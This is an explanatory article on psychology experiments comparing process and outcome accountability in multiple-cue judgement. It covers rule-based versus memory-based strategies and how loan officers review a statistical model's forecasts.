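# Accountability and human review of algorithmic forecasts and decisions

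## What do process accountability, outcome accountability and cue-based judgement mean?

People who make judgements on behalf of an organisation usually have to answer to somebody for them. A bank may ask a loan officer to explain how she decided on an application, which psychologists call process accountability, or it may count how many of her borrowers repay, which they call outcome accountability. Psychologists have compared the two in laboratory experiments since at least the early 1990s. Banks, courts and hospitals have since handed part of this work to statistical models, and many people who once judged cases themselves now review a model's output and have to answer for the result. How far the laboratory findings apply to these reviewers depends partly on the kind of judgement participants made in the experiments.

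### Answering for the process or for the outcome

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research literature, defines accountability as the expectation, stated or understood, that a person may have to justify their beliefs, feelings and actions to other people. A careless loan officer can be punished after a surprise audit, but the audit can't have changed how she read the file, because she didn't expect it.

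Process accountability means that others evaluate a loan officer on how she reached a judgement, whatever its result. Outcome accountability means that they evaluate her only on how accurate or successful the judgement proved. Suppose she reads an application, puts the chance of default at 5 per cent and approves the loan. Under process accountability, her manager asks whether she checked the payslips, what she made of the applicant's other debts, and why she set aside a missed payment two years earlier. If she answers well, she gets a good evaluation even if the borrower later defaults. Under outcome accountability, the manager considers only whether the borrower repaid. A default counts against her, and repayment would count in her favour even if she had approved the loan without opening the file.

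The outcome of a single loan is poor evidence of her skill. If she is right about the 5 per cent, one such loan in twenty will fail. Over twenty independent loans she has only about a 36 per cent chance of no failures, while a careless colleague whose loans each carry a 10 per cent risk still has a 12 per cent chance. Outcome accountability therefore needs many cases to separate skill from luck. It also cannot cover the applicants she turned down, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

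De Langhe's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Contingencies*, draws the same contrast with professional investors, whom employers often evaluate on the money they make, whether or not their analysis was sound. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes most real systems as hybrids that lean towards process or outcomes, with weights that shift from task to task. A bank that both reads a sample of files and tracks defaults has a hybrid system. Those who favour process argue that employees control their procedures but not their luck. Those who favour outcomes reply that procedures can become rituals, which employees follow and then cite as an excuse when results are bad.

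Patil and colleagues point out that process accountability in the laboratory differs from process accountability in the office. Experimenters usually tell participants that an interviewer will ask how they made their judgements, but not what the interviewer will count as a good method. (Participants under outcome accountability more often know the standard, such as a comparison with a statistical model's predictions.) People who have to guess the standard tend to look for the most broadly defensible method, which encourages careful thought. A bank's loan officer, by contrast, can satisfy her evaluators by following the lending manual without thinking much. Both arrangements are called process accountability, but they may not have the same effects.

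### Cues, criterion and error

Many of the experiments use a task psychologists call multiple-cue judgement. A cue is a piece of information about a case that a judge can use, such as an applicant's income or years in her current job. The criterion is the true value the judge is trying to estimate, such as the amount the applicant will repay. In a typical experiment the participant sees the cues, enters an estimate, learns the true value and moves on to the next case, often for a hundred trials or more.

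Judgement error is the root mean square difference between a judge's estimates and the true values, which is the square root of the average squared difference. If the true values of three cases are 7, 4 and 1, and the judge answers 6, 4 and 3, the differences are 1, 0 and 2. Their squares average 1.67, so the judgement error is 1.29. A lower error is better, and zero is perfect. Because the differences are squared, one large miss raises the error more than several small ones with the same total. A judge who is off by 3 in one case and exactly right in the other two has an error of 1.73, compared with 1 for a judge who is off by 1 in all three.

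### Eight phones, scored in two ways

In an elemental task each cue adds its own fixed amount to the criterion. In a configural task the effect of one cue depends on the values of others. A set of eight phones makes the difference concrete, and it is the set with which De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, compared accountability in both kinds of task. The phones differ in colour, shape and number of buttons. Each feature has two versions, so three cues (C1, C2 and C3) with values of 0 or 1 describe every phone, and the criterion is the phone's popularity with elderly customers. In the elemental task the popularity score is

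elemental score = 1 + 3×C1 + 2×C2 + C3

and in the configural task it is

configural score = 7 − (2/3) × (elemental score − 4)²

| Phone | C1 | C2 | C3 | Elemental score | Configural score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6.33 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.33 |
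| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

(The experimenters also added some random noise to the scores, which the table leaves out.)

In the elemental column, switching C1 from 0 to 1 always adds 3 points. In the configural column, the effect of the same switch depends on the other two cues. It adds 6 points if both are 0 (phone 8 becomes phone 4), adds 2 if only C3 is 1, subtracts 2 if only C2 is 1, and subtracts 6 if both are 1 (phone 5 becomes phone 1).

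On the configural scores, adding up cues works no better than giving every phone the average score. An additive rule gives each cue a fixed weight, and the best such rule is the one with the smallest judgement error. Because the set contains every combination of the three cues exactly once, the best weight for a cue is the average score of the four phones that have it minus the average score of the four that lack it. The phones with C1 score 1, 4.33, 6.33 and 7, and those without it score 7, 6.33, 4.33 and 1. Both groups average 4.67, so the weight of C1 is zero. The phones with C2 score 1, 4.33, 7 and 6.33, and those without it score 6.33, 7, 4.33 and 1, so its weight is also zero, as is the weight of C3. The best additive rule therefore predicts the overall average of 4.67 for every phone, and its judgement error is 2.33. On the elemental scores, the best additive rule makes no error.

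This is an extreme case of a configural task. In other configural tasks the cues interact, but an additive rule still gets a good deal right. Stillesjö, Nyberg and Karlsson Wirebring (2019), in *Building Memory Representations for Exemplar-Based Judgment*, had people judge the toxicity of invented bugs whose four features combine multiplicatively. The least important feature raises the rounded toxicity score from 18 to 28 in a bug with all the other dangerous features, but leaves it at 2 in a bug with none of them. Any effect a feature has on toxicity is always in the same direction. A person who added up the features with suitable weights would rank the bugs correctly and misjudge only the size of the differences between them. A result from the phone task may not apply to these milder configural tasks, which may well be more common outside the laboratory.

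### Adding up cues and remembering cases

People can reach the same estimate in different ways. De Langhe imagines two experts who both expect a new phone to sell moderately well. One reasons that its long battery life will help sales and its awkward software will hurt them. The other remembers a similar phone from a few months earlier, which sold moderately well.

The expert who weighs battery against software is using cue abstraction. She begins by learning, from one case after another, how much each cue matters, and she keeps that knowledge as a weight for each cue. She has no need to remember the cases themselves. When a new phone arrives she takes its cues one at a time, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results to a starting value a:

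judgement = a + b1×C1 + b2×C2 + b3×C3

Someone who has learned the elemental phone task perfectly knows that the starting value is 1 and the weights are 3, 2 and 1. For phone 3 she computes 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 5, and she could use the same method for a phone she had never seen.

The expert who thinks of an earlier phone is using exemplar memory. He stores whole cases together with their true values, and he never works out what any single feature is worth. Izydorczyk and Bröder (2021), in *Exemplar-based judgment or direct recall*, set out the formula that researchers commonly use for this process. The judge compares the new case with each remembered case, cue by cue. Similarity starts at 1, and every cue on which the two cases differ multiplies it by s, a number between 0 and 1. The estimate is then the average of the remembered values, in which similar cases weigh more:

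similarity = s^(number of cues that differ)

judgement = sum of (similarity × remembered value) ÷ sum of similarities

In an example with s = 0.2, a judge in the configural task remembers three phones: phone 1 (score 1), phone 4 (score 7) and phone 8 (score 1). He now sees phone 2, whose cue values are 1, 1 and 0. Phone 1 differs from it only on C3 and phone 4 only on C2, so each has a similarity of 0.2. Phone 8 differs on both C1 and C2, so its similarity is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Multiplying each remembered score by its similarity gives 0.2, 1.4 and 0.04, which add up to 1.64. The similarities add up to 0.44. The judge's estimate is 1.64 ÷ 0.44 = 3.73, and the true score is 4.33.

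The formula's answer depends heavily on s. If s = 1, all memories count equally, so the judge would give every phone a 3, the average of his three remembered scores. If s = 0, only memories of an identical phone count, so the formula gives no answer when he has none.

De Langhe notes that exemplar memory can serve in either kind of task, provided that similar cases have similar values. The configural phones fit that condition poorly. Phone 1 has a score of 1, while the three phones that differ from it on just one cue score 4.33, 6.33 and 7. The same three memories produce an estimate of 3.73 for phone 3, whose true score is 6.33. The judge can still improve his estimates because there are only eight phones and he sees each of them repeatedly. Once he remembers phone 3 itself, it enters the average with a similarity of 1, and his estimate for it rises from 3.73 to 5.54. A smaller s would bring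 the estimate closer to the true score.

Izydorczyk and Bröder think that recall is a separate process. On their account, a person who recognises a well-learned case recalls its value, and averages over similar cases only when recall fails. They showed, in a computer simulation and a reanalysis of five experiments, that fitting the same formula to both kinds of answer gives a value of s that is too close to zero. The distinction also matters outside the laboratory. A loan officer rarely meets the same applicant twice, so she usually has no identical case to recall, but she can average over similar applicants.

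### Which strategy people use, and how researchers can tell

Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson (2008) argued for a division of labour between the two strategies. According to the summary of this line of work in *Identifying similarity- and rule-based processes in quantitative judgments* (Seitz, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), people tend to use an additive rule when the cues combine additively and to rely on remembered cases when they do not. The proposed explanation is limited mental capacity. People can learn additive weights from experience, but they rarely learn a rule that includes interactions between cues, so they have to rely on memory instead.

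This is only a tendency. In *A Similarity-Based Process for Human Judgment in the Parietal Cortex*, Karlsson Wirebring, Stillesjö and colleagues (2018) recruited 137 people to learn either an additive or a multiplicative task without advice on strategy. They selected for brain scanning the 41 people whose answers best fitted the expected strategy. Some of the other 96 may have failed to learn the task, but one can hardly infer from that number that the structure of a task dictates how people approach it.

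Good performance does not show which strategy a person used, because someone who has memorised all eight phones will do as well on the elemental scores as someone who has learned the weights. Researchers therefore fit both formulas to each participant's answers and check which comes closer. The comparison is most informative on new cases with extreme values. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so a judge who relies only on remembered cases cannot go beyond the values he has learned, while a judge with a rule can. In the study by Stillesjö and colleagues, the most toxic bug in training had a toxicity of 18, and the final test included a bug with a toxicity of 28, for which a participant using only the exemplar formula could have answered no higher than 18.

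Seitz and colleagues added a second kind of evidence, from eye movements. People who recall something tend to look at the place where they saw it, even when the place is now blank. Forty-eight students learned four geometrical figures, each with its own numerical value and its own corner of the screen. They then judged all sixteen possible figures, each of which flashed up in the centre for about 0.4 seconds, while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at the empty corners. The true values followed a multiplicative formula. From the answers alone, the researchers estimated for each student a weight α between 0 (all rule) and 1 (all similarity):

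judgement = α × exemplar estimate + (1 − α) × rule estimate

Students with a higher α looked at the empty corners more, but the correlation was modest (Kendall's τ = 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement in rank). The 16 students who leaned towards similarity spent 30 per cent of their measured gaze time on the corners, against 13 per cent for the 32 who leaned towards a rule. The groups also judged the extreme figures differently. For the figure with the highest true value, 29, the rule group gave 25.3 on average and the similarity group gave 21.8. The agreement between two quite different measurements is good reason to think that the formulas capture something real about how people judge, but nobody knows yet whether looking at the corner helps people remember or just happens while they remember.

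The same study fits poorly with a strict division in which people use rules for additive tasks and similarity for multiplicative ones. Its task was multiplicative, yet two thirds of the students leaned towards a rule, and the average α was 0.40. Similarity played a larger part than in a companion study with an additive formula, so the task's structure did shift people in the expected direction, but only partly. The choice of strategy made no reliable difference to accuracy across the sixteen figures, presumably because an additive rule approximates this kind of task fairly well.

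People may also use both strategies at once. Karlsson Wirebring and colleagues scanned the brains of 74 people, telling some to use a rule and some to compare with memorised cases. The precuneus, a brain region that other studies link to memory for past events, was active in every group, and the more active it was, the better the exemplar formula fitted the person's answers. The researchers conclude that people compare with remembered cases in parallel with using rules. This is again a correlation across people, but it fits with the intermediate values of α, and "rule user" is probably best read as someone who relies more on rules than on remembered cases.

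### Three ways of reviewing a model's output

None of these tasks includes a model. Once the bank installs one that estimates each applicant's chance of default, the loan officer becomes a reviewer, a person who sees the model's output and may accept, change or reject it. She makes an override if she replaces or alters the output. She gives sign-off if the decision takes effect only with her formal approval and she answers for it afterwards. She may also have private information, meaning facts that the model lacks, such as an applicant's promotion that the employer confirmed by phone.

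It matters a lot when she sees the model's output. The bank can have her read the application and record her own estimate before she sees the model's. If she writes down 10 per cent, sees that the model's figure is 30 per cent and settles on 15, the bank learns both what she thought on her own and that the output moved her a quarter of the way to the model's figure. This takes more of her time, because she has to work through every file as if there were no model.

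Alternatively, the model's output is on her screen when she opens the file, and she approves or overrides it. This is quicker, but the record contains only the model's figure and the final decision. If she approves, nobody can tell afterwards whether she checked the file first. The worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of finding and checking evidence oneself.

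Alternatively, the bank can let the model decide most applications and send the officer only flagged ones, such as very large loans or cases where the model's estimate is close to the cut-off. She can then give each file more attention, but she can't correct mistakes in files she never sees. If the model makes 100 mistakes in a year and the flags catch 60 of them, even a perfect reviewer can correct only those 60. The bank also still has to decide whether she sees the model's estimate before or after she judges a flagged file.

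Under any of these arrangements, she can over-rely on the model by accepting its output when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting or diluting its output when it is right. The officer who moved only from 10 to 15 per cent under-relied on the model if 30 was the correct figure. Her override rate alone is not enough to diagnose either error, because a rate of 5 per cent may be too high for a very accurate model and far too low for a bad one.

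Under process accountability, a reviewer would have to explain how she checked the algorithm's outputs, including those she left unchanged. Under outcome accountability, the bank could hold her to the accuracy of every final decision or only to the accuracy of her overrides. If it counts only her overrides, her safest course is never to override the algorithm.

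## Does accountability for process produce better judgement than accountability for outcomes?

Most psychologists who studied the question long thought that process accountability produced better judgement. Patil and colleagues list the experiments behind this view, in which people under process accountability gave up on failing investments sooner, gave better-calibrated probabilities, paid closer attention and searched more thoroughly for information. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga later found that the advantage did not extend to configural tasks. The earlier evidence is also weaker than it looks, because several of the best-known experiments had no outcome-accountability condition and only compared people who expected to explain themselves with people who were not accountable to anyone.

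### Failing projects and probability estimates

People often put more money into a losing project because they have already spent so much on it. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of getting them to stop. Three worked best: making a bad result less threatening to the person in charge, setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if the project missed it, and evaluating people on their decision process instead of their results.

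Outcome accountability could lead a manager to continue a project she should stop. Suppose a project has cost 8 million dollars, and spending another 3 million would give it a 20 per cent chance of earning 10 million and an 80 per cent chance of earning nothing. The extra 3 million would return 2 million on average, so the company should stop. But a manager whose evaluation depends on whether the project succeeds has a 20 per cent chance of a good evaluation if she continues and no chance if she stops. Under process accountability, she could show her evaluators the calculation and close the project without hurting her evaluation.

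An older experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) fits this account. Decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board of directors. Tetlock and Mellers, in a 2011 chapter for the National Academies, cite Simonson and Staw as evidence that accountability makes people put more money into failing projects. That is compatible with the favourable reading if accountability for outcomes causes this tendency and accountability for process counteracts it. However, Simonson and Staw's finding is less secure than its fame suggests, because FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a two-study replication from 2021 as failed.

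Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) made the same comparison for probability judgements rather than investments. They argued from three experiments that process accountability helps judgement and outcome accountability can harm it. Patil and colleagues cite the paper as finding that process accountability improves calibration. A judge is well calibrated if events she gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time.

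Calibration is only part of accuracy. Suppose that 20 of 100 borrowers default. A loan officer gives 50 of the borrowers a 70 per cent chance of default, and 20 of them default. She gives the other 50 no chance of default, and all of them repay. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, her judgement error is 0.41. Changing every 70 to a 40 would reduce it to 0.35 and make her perfectly calibrated, without her learning anything new about the borrowers. A colleague who gives all 100 borrowers a 20 per cent chance is also perfectly calibrated. His error is 0.40, slightly below her original 0.41, although he can't tell a good borrower from a bad one. Better calibration is therefore a gain, but it doesn't show that people under process accountability had become better at telling cases apart.

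### When having to explain leads to careful thought

Lerner and Tetlock's review found that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. These include that the judge knows she will be accountable before she forms her judgement, that she doesn't know her audience's views, and that the audience is interested in how she reached her judgement. If a loan officer knows that her manager likes to approve loans, she can simply approve them. If she learns only after a decision that she must explain it, she will probably look for arguments in its favour.

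In an experiment that varied the audience and the timing, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised one group complete confidentiality. Everyone else expected to have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some knew nothing about this person, some believed the person was consistently liberal, and some believed the person was consistently conservative. Participants also wrote down their thoughts on each policy, either before or after they marked their opinions on a scale.

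Coders then scored the thoughts for integrative complexity, a measure of how many perspectives a person considers and how well the person connects them. On the scale of 1 to 7, a score of 1 means a single perspective and 3 means at least two perspectives with no connection between them.

| Audience | Thoughts written before giving an opinion | Thoughts written after giving an opinion |
|---|---|---|
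| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they didn't know the audience's views and had not yet committed themselves to a position. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism, because people look for the objections a critic might raise and try to deal with them in advance. After people had committed themselves, accountability had the opposite effect. Those who expected to defend an opinion wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts than those who expected no conversation.

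People who knew their audience's views shifted their own towards them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more liberal, people with no audience averaged 4.80, compared with 5.49 for those with a liberal audience and 4.37 for those with a conservative one. This shift appeared only among people who wrote down their thoughts first, although the researchers had expected conformity to be an easy, almost automatic shortcut. They concluded that these participants had made an effort to adopt the other person's point of view.

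The experiment is limited evidence for process accountability. The differences in complexity are small, and even the best group averaged well below 3. An opinion on the death penalty can't be right or wrong in the way a forecast about a borrower can, so more complex thoughts need not be more accurate. All the accountable participants also knew about the conversation before they gave an opinion, so the experiment shows that commitment matters but doesn't compare early notice with late notice.

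Tetlock and Kim (1987) asked people to predict how others had answered a personality test. Those who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident, and more complex thinking statistically accounted for both improvements. This is probably the best evidence that self-criticism can improve a judgement as well as make it sound more balanced.

### Why questions about process might help

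Outcome accountability also encourages self-criticism. A loan officer who loses her bonus when a borrower defaults, for example, has a strong reason to look for flaws in her own reasoning. Self-criticism alone therefore can't explain why process accountability should do better, and psychologists have proposed that the two kinds of accountability differ in what people attend to and how much pressure they feel.

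Outcome accountability requires accuracy without showing people how to achieve it. The explanation based on attention is that an officer who expects questions about her method has to think about it, which gives her more reason to understand the task. Patil and colleagues report the same argument from health care, where process measures show clinicians which steps they could change. They cite Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) for evidence that process accountability makes people more attentive, and Doney and Armstrong (1996) for evidence that it leads them to search for and analyse information more thoroughly.

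Markman and Tetlock found in *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals* that participants accountable for their decision process distinguished more sharply between clear wins and wins that were nearly losses, and between clear losses and losses that were nearly wins, than participants accountable only for the outcome. This suggests that the process-accountable participants paid more attention to how the result came about. It is only indirect support for better judgement, because a near miss may be luck and people can learn the wrong lesson from it.

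Siegel-Jacobs and Yates proposed the explanation based on pressure. Some stress can help performance, but they suggested that outcome accountability creates too much and makes thinking rigid. People under process accountability can feel safe as long as they use a method they can defend. Simonson and Staw's experiment offers some support, because making failure less threatening also helped people abandon a losing project. Process accountability may have worked there mainly by removing the threat.

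Still, explaining oneself is stressful too. In the experiment on political opinions, accountable people rated their nervousness at 4.30 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.11 for people with no audience, although they faced no accuracy target or financial penalty. They also reported having more fun (3.93 against 3.15). The stress explanation requires that outcome accountability cause much more stress than this, and that the stress be what harms judgement. A difference in performance alone doesn't establish either, so this is the least well supported of the proposed mechanisms.

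### When more thought makes judgement worse

Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences how people make decisions, but not always for the better. One of his experiments is an example. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) tested whether having to explain a prediction would reduce or increase the dilution effect, the tendency to make a less extreme prediction when irrelevant facts accompany a useful one.

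In one experiment, 160 students predicted the grade point average of a student called Robert. Some learned only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned facts that earlier raters had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month and described himself as cheerful. Another group received further evidence that supported the same prediction as his study hours, and another received evidence that supported the opposite prediction. The experimenters told participants that the university average was about 3.0 and that they should predict this figure if they had no useful information. Accountable students expected a recorded interview about the kinds of information people use to form impressions of others, while the rest were promised confidentiality.

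The table gives the average distance between the predictions and 3.0. A larger number means a more extreme prediction, whether high or low.

| Information about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and opposing evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Study hours and supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 |

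Irrelevant facts reduced the distance between students' predictions and the average by a little under half when the students answered to nobody, and by more than four fifths when they were accountable. The accountable students' predictions ended up almost as close to the average as those of students given real evidence against their first impression. The result was similar when the same students estimated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. On an 11-point scale, irrelevant facts reduced the predictions' distance from the midpoint from 2.35 to 1.45 points without accountability, and from 2.55 to 0.45 points with it.

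The accountable students seem to have used everything they received, whether or not it was useful. In their notes, one took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality and therefore of poor grades, and another decided that a man who plays sports must have plenty of energy and would do well. Caution alone doesn't seem to explain their predictions, though a prediction near the average is easy to defend. They were no more cautious than the other students when they knew only Robert's study hours, and they made more extreme predictions than the others when they had additional supporting evidence.

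The likely cause is the same complex thinking that helped in the personality task. Among students who received irrelevant facts, the accountable ones scored 2.10 for complexity in the task about Robert, compared with 1.50 for the others. When Tetlock and Boettger held complexity constant statistically, the correlation between accountability and the extremity of these predictions shrank from −0.36 to −0.21, so complexity accounts for part of the effect, though probably not all.

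Tetlock and Boettger also question whether the students made a mistake. In ordinary conversation people mention facts because they are relevant, so a student could reasonably assume that the experimenter had included the tennis for a reason. The experimenters did say that the information might not be useful, but a sentence in the instructions may not overcome such an ingrained assumption. This defence is much weaker when nobody has selected the facts, as when a loan officer reads through a year of bank statements.

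The interview in this experiment was about the use of information, so it was a form of process accountability. Dilution is therefore a drawback of process accountability, which the other experiments favour. Tetlock and Boettger had no group that was accountable for outcomes, so it is unclear how one would compare. A bonus for accuracy might also have tempted students to use every fact. If they had made many predictions and learned the true grades each time, they might have discovered that tennis didn't matter, but that benefit would have come from feedback, which people can get under either kind of accountability.

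### Choosing the method that is easiest to defend

People can conform in their methods as well as in their opinions. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) simulated a meeting about advertising copy, where managers answer to different superiors. Supervisors in an agency's research department tend to favour numbers and analysis, while creative staff favour empathy and personal judgement. Brown argues that having to justify themselves can make managers more attached to their own side's preferred method, which makes agreement harder and may not improve the decision.

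A similar problem can arise without any known preference. Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006) found that people under process accountability were prone to the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better option more popular. Suppose a bank is choosing between a cheap software package and a more reliable one, and a supplier then offers a third that is less reliable than the second and costs more. The third package should make no difference, but it makes the second easier to justify, because the second beats it on both price and reliability. A person who expects to explain the choice may find that argument attractive. Slaughter and colleagues also found that process accountability led to narrower decision strategies, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that it always makes people consider more.

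Outcome accountability makes it easier to abandon an established method. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people an additive rule for a task with uncertain answers, and those accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow it. Patil and colleagues interpret this as a willingness to look for something better than the approved procedure. But searching helps only if something better exists and people can find it. If the rule is already as good as the available cues allow, each departure is more likely to add an error than to remove one.

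*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes two dangers, sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. Which matters more depends on how good the rules are, so a comparison of process and outcome accountability that ignores the quality of the rules can favour either one.

### What each arrangement tells people about trust

Patil and colleagues raise a more basic problem with the experiments. Telling people that they must answer to someone also conveys what that person thinks of their competence and honesty. Patil and colleagues suspect that experimenters have usually sent a friendlier message to participants under process accountability than to those under outcome accountability.

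Researchers usually promised the process groups an interview, as in Ashton's work on bond ratings, and participants could easily take this as a sign that the researchers valued their views. Outcome groups often had no interview and earned money for accurate answers, as in the experiments of Siegel-Jacobs and Yates. If the process group then did better, the reason might be that its members felt respected. This objection is weaker for Simonson and Staw, who used interviews for both kinds of accountability, although the tone still differed because the outcome group expected to explain why it had succeeded or failed.

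Small changes in the wording of instructions can alter their message. Researchers can ask participants to explain how they reached a conclusion or tell them that they will be required to, and can invite them to help the researchers understand their views or demand that they defend them. Process accountability can also signal distrust. A bank that makes a loan officer record every step may make her think it doubts her ability to choose a sensible method, and Patil and colleagues cite research in which close monitoring made people less creative and less trustworthy. They predict that process accountability loses much of its benefit when it signals distrust, and that both process and outcome accountability work better when they leave people feeling trusted and in control of their work.

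This criticism is plausible but has not yet been demonstrated. Patil and colleagues themselves say that researchers have not fully investigated the effects of these signals. A direct test would need at least four groups, with respectful and suspicious versions of both process and outcome accountability. If the process groups did better in both versions, the older explanation would still hold. If only the respectful groups did well, much of the apparent advantage of process accountability would come from how experimenters treated people.

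Outside the laboratory, outcome accountability may be hard to separate from distrust. In a field study that Patil and colleagues describe, managers often assumed that employees could fake good procedure more easily than good results, so they preferred outcome accountability for employees they distrusted. An employee who learns that only results will count may therefore be right to infer some distrust.

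## Why does the advantage disappear when cues interact?

Having to explain a judgement may push people to look for a rule without helping them remember cases. If so, process accountability should improve judgement in elemental tasks, where an additive rule works, and do much less in configural tasks, where it doesn't. De Langhe and his co-authors tested this prediction in three experiments with invented mobile phones. Earlier comparisons of process and outcome accountability in multiple-cue judgement had used only elemental tasks.

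The researchers were less sure how process accountability would affect the use of memory than the use of rules. Accountability makes people more attentive, which should help if storing and retrieving cases takes effort but make little difference if it is largely automatic. There was even some reason to expect harm. Wilson, Hodges and Lafleur (1995) had people form an impression of someone from 14 descriptions and then prompted positive or negative thoughts about that person. Those who had to analyse their reasons for liking or disliking the person were swayed by these thoughts, while those who had to recall the person's behaviour stayed closer to their first impression. De Langhe and his co-authors therefore predicted only that the advantage of process accountability would be smaller in configural tasks.

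### Study 1: the same phones under two scoring rules

In Study 1, 131 students learned to predict either the elemental or the configural scores of the eight phones described earlier, on a scale from 0 to 8. For each student, the computer randomly chose which of the three features would count most. Each phone appeared in 15 of the 120 trials, and students saw the phone's popularity score after each prediction. The reported statistics imply that 63 students had the elemental task and 68 had the configural one.

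Just before the task, the researchers told some students that their evaluation would depend on their strategy, not their accuracy. These students expected to justify how they had made their predictions in an interview afterwards and to be scored on the quality of that justification. The others learned that their score would depend only on accuracy. All the students signed a form allowing the researchers to show their score to other participants and to instructors. Both groups received the same feedback on every trial, so they had the same information about the phones.

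The average judgement error was 1.37 in the elemental task and 2.35 in the configural task. In the elemental task, students under process accountability were significantly more accurate, by about 0.21 points based on the published regression coefficients. In the configural task, their error was about 0.04 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers tested whether the effect of accountability differed between the tasks, and it did (p = 0.02). They tested this directly because two similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold, so a significant difference in one task and a non-significant one in the other would not be enough to show that the task matters.

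The researchers also measured epistemic motivation, the wish to understand a problem thoroughly. After the task, students rated ten statements such as "I tackled this task systematically" on a scale from 1 to 5. Those under process accountability averaged 3.82, and those under outcome accountability averaged 3.54. This gap did not differ reliably between the tasks. Students with higher ratings made smaller errors in the elemental task, but not in the configural one.

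De Langhe and his co-authors conclude that process accountability makes people more eager to understand the task, and that this helps only when there is an additive rule to find. When they controlled for motivation, the interaction between accountability and task structure was no longer significant. But its coefficient shrank by only about a third, from 0.062 to 0.041, so motivation can explain at most part of the pattern.

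The ratings are also hard to interpret because students gave them after 120 rounds of feedback. A student who saw that her predictions were good could easily conclude that she had been systematic. Students in the configural task, who were doing badly, rated themselves lower than those in the elemental task (3.53 against 3.84). The researchers read this as a sign that epistemic motivation is closely tied to cue abstraction, but discouragement would also lower the ratings.

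### Study 2: who benefits from having to explain

Study 2 repeated the comparison with 87 students and new formulas, with scores from 0 to 10:

elemental score = 1 + 5×C1 + 3×C2 + C3

configural score = 4 × (elemental score) − 0.4 × (elemental score)²

In the elemental task, the average error was 2.46 under process accountability and 2.73 under outcome accountability. The configural task again showed no significant difference. The interaction only just reached significance (p = 0.04), but a second result in the same direction makes it less likely that the first was due to chance.

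The students also solved six puzzles from Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a widely used test of reasoning. Each puzzle is a grid of nine figures with one missing, and the test taker must work out the rules that connect the others. The researchers chose this test because finding rules and keeping several in mind matter for cue abstraction, but much less for remembering cases.

In the elemental task, process accountability helped students with lower puzzle scores. Students one standard deviation below the average score were clearly more accurate under process accountability than under outcome accountability, while students one standard deviation above it did equally well under either. Students with higher puzzle scores made smaller errors under outcome accountability, but puzzle scores made no significant difference under process accountability.

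A likely explanation is that people who are good at finding rules look for them anyway, while others do so mainly when they expect to explain themselves. If so, a bank that started asking its analysts about their methods might see improvement mostly among the weaker ones. However, the reported statistics imply that only 19 students did the elemental task under process accountability and 24 under outcome accountability, which are small groups for a claim about how the effect varies from person to person.

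### Study 3: tracing the gain to cue abstraction

Neither of these experiments measured how students reached their predictions. Study 3 did, using 86 students and only an elemental task. The phones now had four features, which made 16 possible phones:

score = 4×C1 + 3×C2 + 2×C3 + C4

The researchers added random noise of up to half a point. Students first learned from 110 trials with feedback, in which they saw only 11 of the 16 phones. They then judged all 16 twice without feedback.

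This design allowed the researchers to use separate sets of answers for separate purposes:

1. From the second half of the training, they estimated each student's weights under the cue abstraction formula. They also fitted the exemplar formula to the same answers, with a separate similarity value for each cue.
2. They used each formula to predict how the student would judge the five phones she had never seen, and measured how well those predictions matched her actual answers.
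3. They measured her judgement error on the 11 familiar phones in the final test.

A formula fits well in step 2 if it comes close to the student's answers, even when those answers are wrong. Suppose a student's training answers imply a starting value of 1 and weights of 3, 3, 1 and 1. For a new phone with only C1 and C3, the cue abstraction formula predicts that she will answer 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. If she answers 5, the formula has described her judgement perfectly, although the true score is 6. Testing the formulas on new phones matters because a formula with several adjustable numbers can match old answers partly by luck. The researchers also tied the starting value to the weights, so that each formula had four adjustable numbers and neither gained flexibility from having more.

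The average error was 1.38 under process accountability and 1.71 under outcome accountability. The students had also filled in a 20-item questionnaire about how much they enjoy analytical thinking and how good they think they are at it. As with the puzzles in Study 2, process accountability mostly helped students who scored low on the questionnaire. The regression coefficients imply that it reduced the error by about 0.59 points for students one standard deviation below the average score, and by only 0.07 points for those one standard deviation above it.

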